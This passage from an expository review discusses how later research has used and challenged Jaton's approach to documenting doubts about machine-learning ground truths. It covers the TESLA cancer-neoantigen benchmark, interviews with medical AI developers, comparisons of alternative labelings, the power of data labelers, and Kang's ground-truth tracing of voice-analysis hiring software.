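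Asking people questions may be an easier way to get them to voice doubts. All 12 participants without a datasheet named at least one ethical issue by the end of the interview. Three did so when Boyd asked general questions about their plans and the limits of the data, and five more when she asked directly whether they had noticed any ethical or legal issues.

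## How later research has used and challenged the approach

Jaton wrote that techno-moral graphs "still need to be put to the test". A brief search found no study that includes one, and no work by anyone else that clearly cites the 2021 article. Other researchers have taken up his wider work, especially the term "ground-truthing" and the argument that people construct ground truths to suit a task. Jaton had already made that argument in his 2017 study of the saliency detector, so researchers who repeat it may not have adopted what the 2021 article added, which was the link to Mitchell's concept of bias, James's genuine options and the graph.

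In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) follow Jaton's definition of ground truths and agree with him that developers could have made them differently. They cite four of his works, including the 2017 study and *The Constitution of Algorithms*, but not this article. Jaton himself has made little use of the article. His later case study reprints its picture of WIDER FACE and repeats the claim that no algorithm can go beyond its ground truth, but contains no graph.

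### A benchmark for cancer treatment

That case study, Jaton's *Groundwork for AI* (2023), is about TESLA, a consortium that made a benchmark for cancer immunotherapy (treatment that helps a patient's immune system attack a tumor). Jaton reviewed the literature and interviewed 12 bioinformaticians who had taken part.

The benchmark lists neoantigens, fragments of protein that result from a tumor's mutations and appear on the surface of its cells. Healthy cells lack them, so T cells, a type of immune cell, could attack the tumor and spare the rest of the body if they recognize a neoantigen. Neoantigens differ from patient to patient and are nearly impossible to detect directly. Researchers therefore compare genetic sequences from the tumor and from normal tissue, and use an algorithm to predict which fragments will provoke an immune response. By 2016 many teams had written such algorithms,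 but each team judged its own, so nobody knew which was best.

The Parker Institute for Cancer Immunotherapy, a new nonprofit, organized a competition called TESLA to solve this problem. Organizers of such competitions usually have the right answers before they start, but TESLA's organizers used the competitors' predictions to produce them. In fall 2017 they gave 28 teams the sequences of nine patients with melanoma or lung cancer, and six weeks to work on them. Twenty-five teams finished, some proposing 50 candidates and others as many as 100,000.

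The organizers could not afford to test every candidate. As far as possible, they kept each team's top five and the candidates that appeared most often in the teams' top 50, which left 608. Laboratories then tested whether each candidate would bind to the molecules that would display it on a cell, and whether T cells would recognize it. The tests took about six months and cost between $5 million and $10 million, according to the people Jaton interviewed. Thirty-seven candidates passed, and the consortium released them in November 2020 as the first benchmark for predicting neoantigens.

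Some participants complained, reasonably, that the selection left out promising candidates. If only one team noticed a neoantigen and ranked it sixth, the laboratories probably never tested it. The right answers therefore partly reflect what the algorithms of 2017 had in common, and a later algorithm gets no credit for finding neoantigens those algorithms missed.

Biologists soon had doubts about the tests too. The laboratories had measured the reactions of T cells already in patients' blood or tumors. In a 2021 paper that Jaton quotes, Westcott and colleagues pointed out that these cells work badly in advanced tumors, so the tests may have missed real neoantigens. If the tests wrongly rejected just 5% of the other 571 candidates, the true total would be about 66 instead of 37. One of the bioinformaticians also mentioned that a fragment can provoke an immune response without being a useful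 target for treatment. The cost label in the hospital algorithm had a similar weakness.

People kept using the benchmark anyway because it was the only large one for this problem, and replacing it would have meant paying for another round of laboratory work. No standard test could take account of the new findings. The organizers had also followed the best procedures of their time, which the bioinformaticians respected. Jaton understands these reasons, but he warns that researchers in a field with only one benchmark have a motive to play down results that conflict with it.

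A benchmark can also outlast the reasons for its design. Högberg and colleagues give the example of MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. Its makers shrank the images to 28 by 28 pixels in the 1990s because computers were weak, and researchers have since trained thousands of programs that can read digits only at that size.

The TESLA study usefully corrects the 2021 article, which is about choices that developers could have made differently. TESLA's organizers could not have chosen a better test because nobody had one, so more hesitation would not have helped them much. The most serious doubt also arose after they had finished, so a record that ended with the release would have left it out. An assessor should therefore find out what scientists have learned since the release.

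Jaton does not show that the doubtful answers changed the ranking of any algorithm or harmed a patient. He asks where the algorithms and their predictions will have spread by the time a better benchmark exists, but does not trace any of them.

In *How to Build Less Biased Algorithms* (2024), a published response to Jaton's essay on ground truths, a visual studies scholar at the University of Zurich argues that researchers should examine how people use ground truths in each case, as well as how they build them. For example, TESLA's list of 37 neoantigens may be good enough for comparing algorithms in a laboratory but too weak to support the approval of a treatment.

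The response also recommends that humanities scholars join development teams to point out ethical problems before developers build them into an algorithm. The scholar belongs to such a team and reports that the arrangement is possible but takes extra time. This is not yet evidence that it produces better algorithms.

### Doubts among medical researchers

Jaton suspected in 2021 that many projects ignore doubts, but developers of medical AI seem to have many. In *This ground truth is muddy anyway* (2025), Charlotte Högberg reports on interviews with 15 researchers and doctoral students in Denmark, Sweden and the Netherlands, using pseudonyms. Johan trains algorithms to find anomalies in ultrasound images, using labels from a medical register. He knows that a missing entry doesn't prove that nothing was wrong, but he has to assume something to have a ground truth. Aksel, who looks for risk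 factors in health records, said that there are thousands of diagnosis codes and that doctors use perhaps a hundred.

Some of these doubts led to a different ground truth. Niclas and his team predict breast cancer from screening images. They want to find signs that radiologists overlook, so they trust the radiologist's reading less than the patient's condition five years later. The team also prefers data from elite university hospitals, because Niclas had seen studies in which one hospital was up to four times as accurate as another. This probably gives them better labels, but the patients and equipment at an elite hospital may not resemble those elsewhere. Hanna's project used images from a single hospital with one make of scanner, and she worried that her algorithm might learn to recognize tumors only in images from that manufacturer.

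Jaton wants developers to record these kinds of choices, and the researchers Högberg interviewed could explain them when asked. She did not measure how often they wrote the choices down. They had also agreed to discuss their data with a social scientist, so they may be more reflective than most. Even so, some regarded their ground truth as the facts, especially when they had collected the data themselves with sensors. An assessor who finds no written record could still learn a lot from an interview.

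### Comparing several ground truths

Högberg and colleagues want developers to build several ground truths for the same problem and compare the results, rather than only describe the alternatives. One of their examples is a program that classifies terrain on Mars, which could help mission planners choose a landing site for a rover. Its developers first used 14 types of terrain, and the program was 74% accurate. They then sorted the same pixels into 5 broader classes and trained a new program, which was 92% accurate.

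The second program's higher score does not necessarily mean it was better at telling one kind of ground from another. When two classes merge, every correct answer stays correct, and confusing one with the other no longer counts as a mistake. With a single class, accuracy would be 100%. If one of the broad classes combined firm sand with sand that a rover would sink into, planners would need the finer classes despite the lower score. Högberg and colleagues conclude that nobody can say which ground truth is right without knowing how people will use it.

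Comparing ground truths is a better test than counting doubts because it measures how much a choice matters. The researchers who retrained the hospital algorithm on three different labels made this kind of comparison. Högberg and colleagues also cite a 2019 study of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, in which Recht and colleagues found that sampling test images differently could change a program's accuracy by a large amount, even when the images came from the same source.

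The comparison takes little work if developers have kept their original labels, as in the Mars example. A popular mushroom dataset lacks them. Its maker had three categories, edible, poisonous and unknown, and combined the unknown mushrooms with the poisonous ones, which is sensible for anyone who might eat them. But researchers using the dataset can't tell which mushrooms were unknown, so they can't find out whether the decision affected their results. A record of the original categories would have had an obvious practical use, whether or not anyone had scruples about combining them.

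Comparing ground truths is much more expensive when each one requires new laboratory tests, as another version of TESLA would. Högberg and colleagues expect the objection that documentation and comparison are too burdensome. They answer that reliable ground truths require this work, and that developers should weigh the expense against the harm of overestimating a system. In one of their examples, undocumented processing of the scans in public MRI datasets had made the problem artificially easy. A model's performance dropped by 47% when researchers applied it to newly collected scans.

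This answer is right about the benefits but includes little about who would do the work. Developers would do most of it, while patients and later users would gain the most. Högberg and colleagues do suggest that conferences add questions about ground truths to their submission checklists and reviews. That would give academic researchers a reason to make the effort, but it would have no effect on a company that doesn't publish.

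### Who can refuse

Högberg chose her interviewees because they were experts with some authority, which people who label data for a living often lack. In *Studying Up Machine Learning Data* (2022), Milagros Miceli, Julian Posada and Tianling Yang argue that researchers who talk about bias overlook this difference in power. Their view is the main rival to Jaton's in fairness research.

Miceli and colleagues begin with Facebook's rule that users must go by their real names. In 2015 the company canceled the accounts of hundreds of Indigenous users in North America after its algorithm failed to recognize their names as real. Someone looking for bias would say that the training data contained too few such names and would add more. Miceli and colleagues don't think adding names is wrong, but it would leave Facebook free to decide what a real name is, and nobody would have asked whether the company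 needed the rule.

They similarly object to studies that blame biased labels on individual workers' opinions. Labelers generally follow a client's instructions, and a platform can ban them if they don't. Miceli and colleagues interviewed some of these workers in Venezuela and Argentina. Melba, a retired Venezuelan, had a monthly pension worth one US dollar and labeled data to supplement it. The Argentine workers earned about $1.80 an hour. People in this position take a risk if they question a category.

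Miceli and colleagues mainly criticize researchers who treat bias as a departure from the truth. This criticism doesn't apply to Jaton, who also thinks that there is no neutral dataset to depart from. None of their paper's 94 references is to him.

Jaton has a reasonable reply to the charge that talk of bias hides labor and power, because his approach already covers labelers' pay and doubts about crowdsourcing companies. He calls the social and economic effects of crowdsourced labeling "often worrying", and he praises organizations that invite lay people to investigate alongside computer scientists. An assessor using his approach can therefore ask about wages or about who defined the categories.

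But the approach does not require anyone to ask those questions. Jaton takes the point of view of the people who build algorithms, and a doubt counts only if they investigate it. If Melba finds a category insulting but says nothing because she needs the money, the project's graph will be the same as if she had no objection. Lay people can take part only if the organization invites them, and Jaton does not propose giving them the power to stop anything.

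An assessor could fix some of this by noting who raised each doubt, who made the decision, and whether whoever raised the doubt could have refused the work without losing their income. Miceli and colleagues likewise want documentation to cover the hierarchy behind a dataset as well as its contents. They admit this is difficult, because companies often treat such information as secret and workers who fear a ban are unlikely to criticize their instructions in writing. An outsider would probably have to speak to the workers in confidence.

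The evidence for this rival view is also incomplete. Miceli and colleagues wrote a commentary. Their interviews found that labelers are poor and dependent, but they did not trace any particular error in a dataset to that dependence. The study of the hospital algorithm connected a choice of label to a harm much more closely.

### Stakes, and the choice not to build

An assessor also has to consider what a system is for. Kang (2023), in *Ground Truth Tracings (GTT)*, studied the industry that makes software for evaluating voices. One product analyzes a job candidate's voice to predict whether the person will fit into a team. Kang traces how developers turn a complex quality such as "employee fit" into numbers that a program can learn from, and examines what they have to assume to do so. Kang concludes that machine learning is not suited to this task and that the product is unlikely to be as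 reliable as its marketing suggests. Jaton describes his TESLA study as a practical application of this kind of tracing, so it is closer to Kang's method than to the graph he had proposed two years earlier.

Kang acknowledges that tracing does not directly deal with subjectivity, stakes or power, and adds a "Learnability-Stakes" table to help people judge whether a system is ethically as well as technically sound. Jaton's count of doubts does not take stakes into account. Three documented doubts about a program that crops photographs carry as much weight as three about a program that rejects job applicants, although a mistake by the second could leave someone without an income. Judging the stakes means deciding which harms matter most, so an assessor who uses Kang's table still needs moral principles.

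Kang's verdict on the voice software also raises the option of not building the system at all, which Jaton's graph could hardly include. A team might look into its doubts about judging job candidates by their voices and give up the project. It would have taken its doubts more seriously than most teams do, but without an algorithm it would have no graph to publish.
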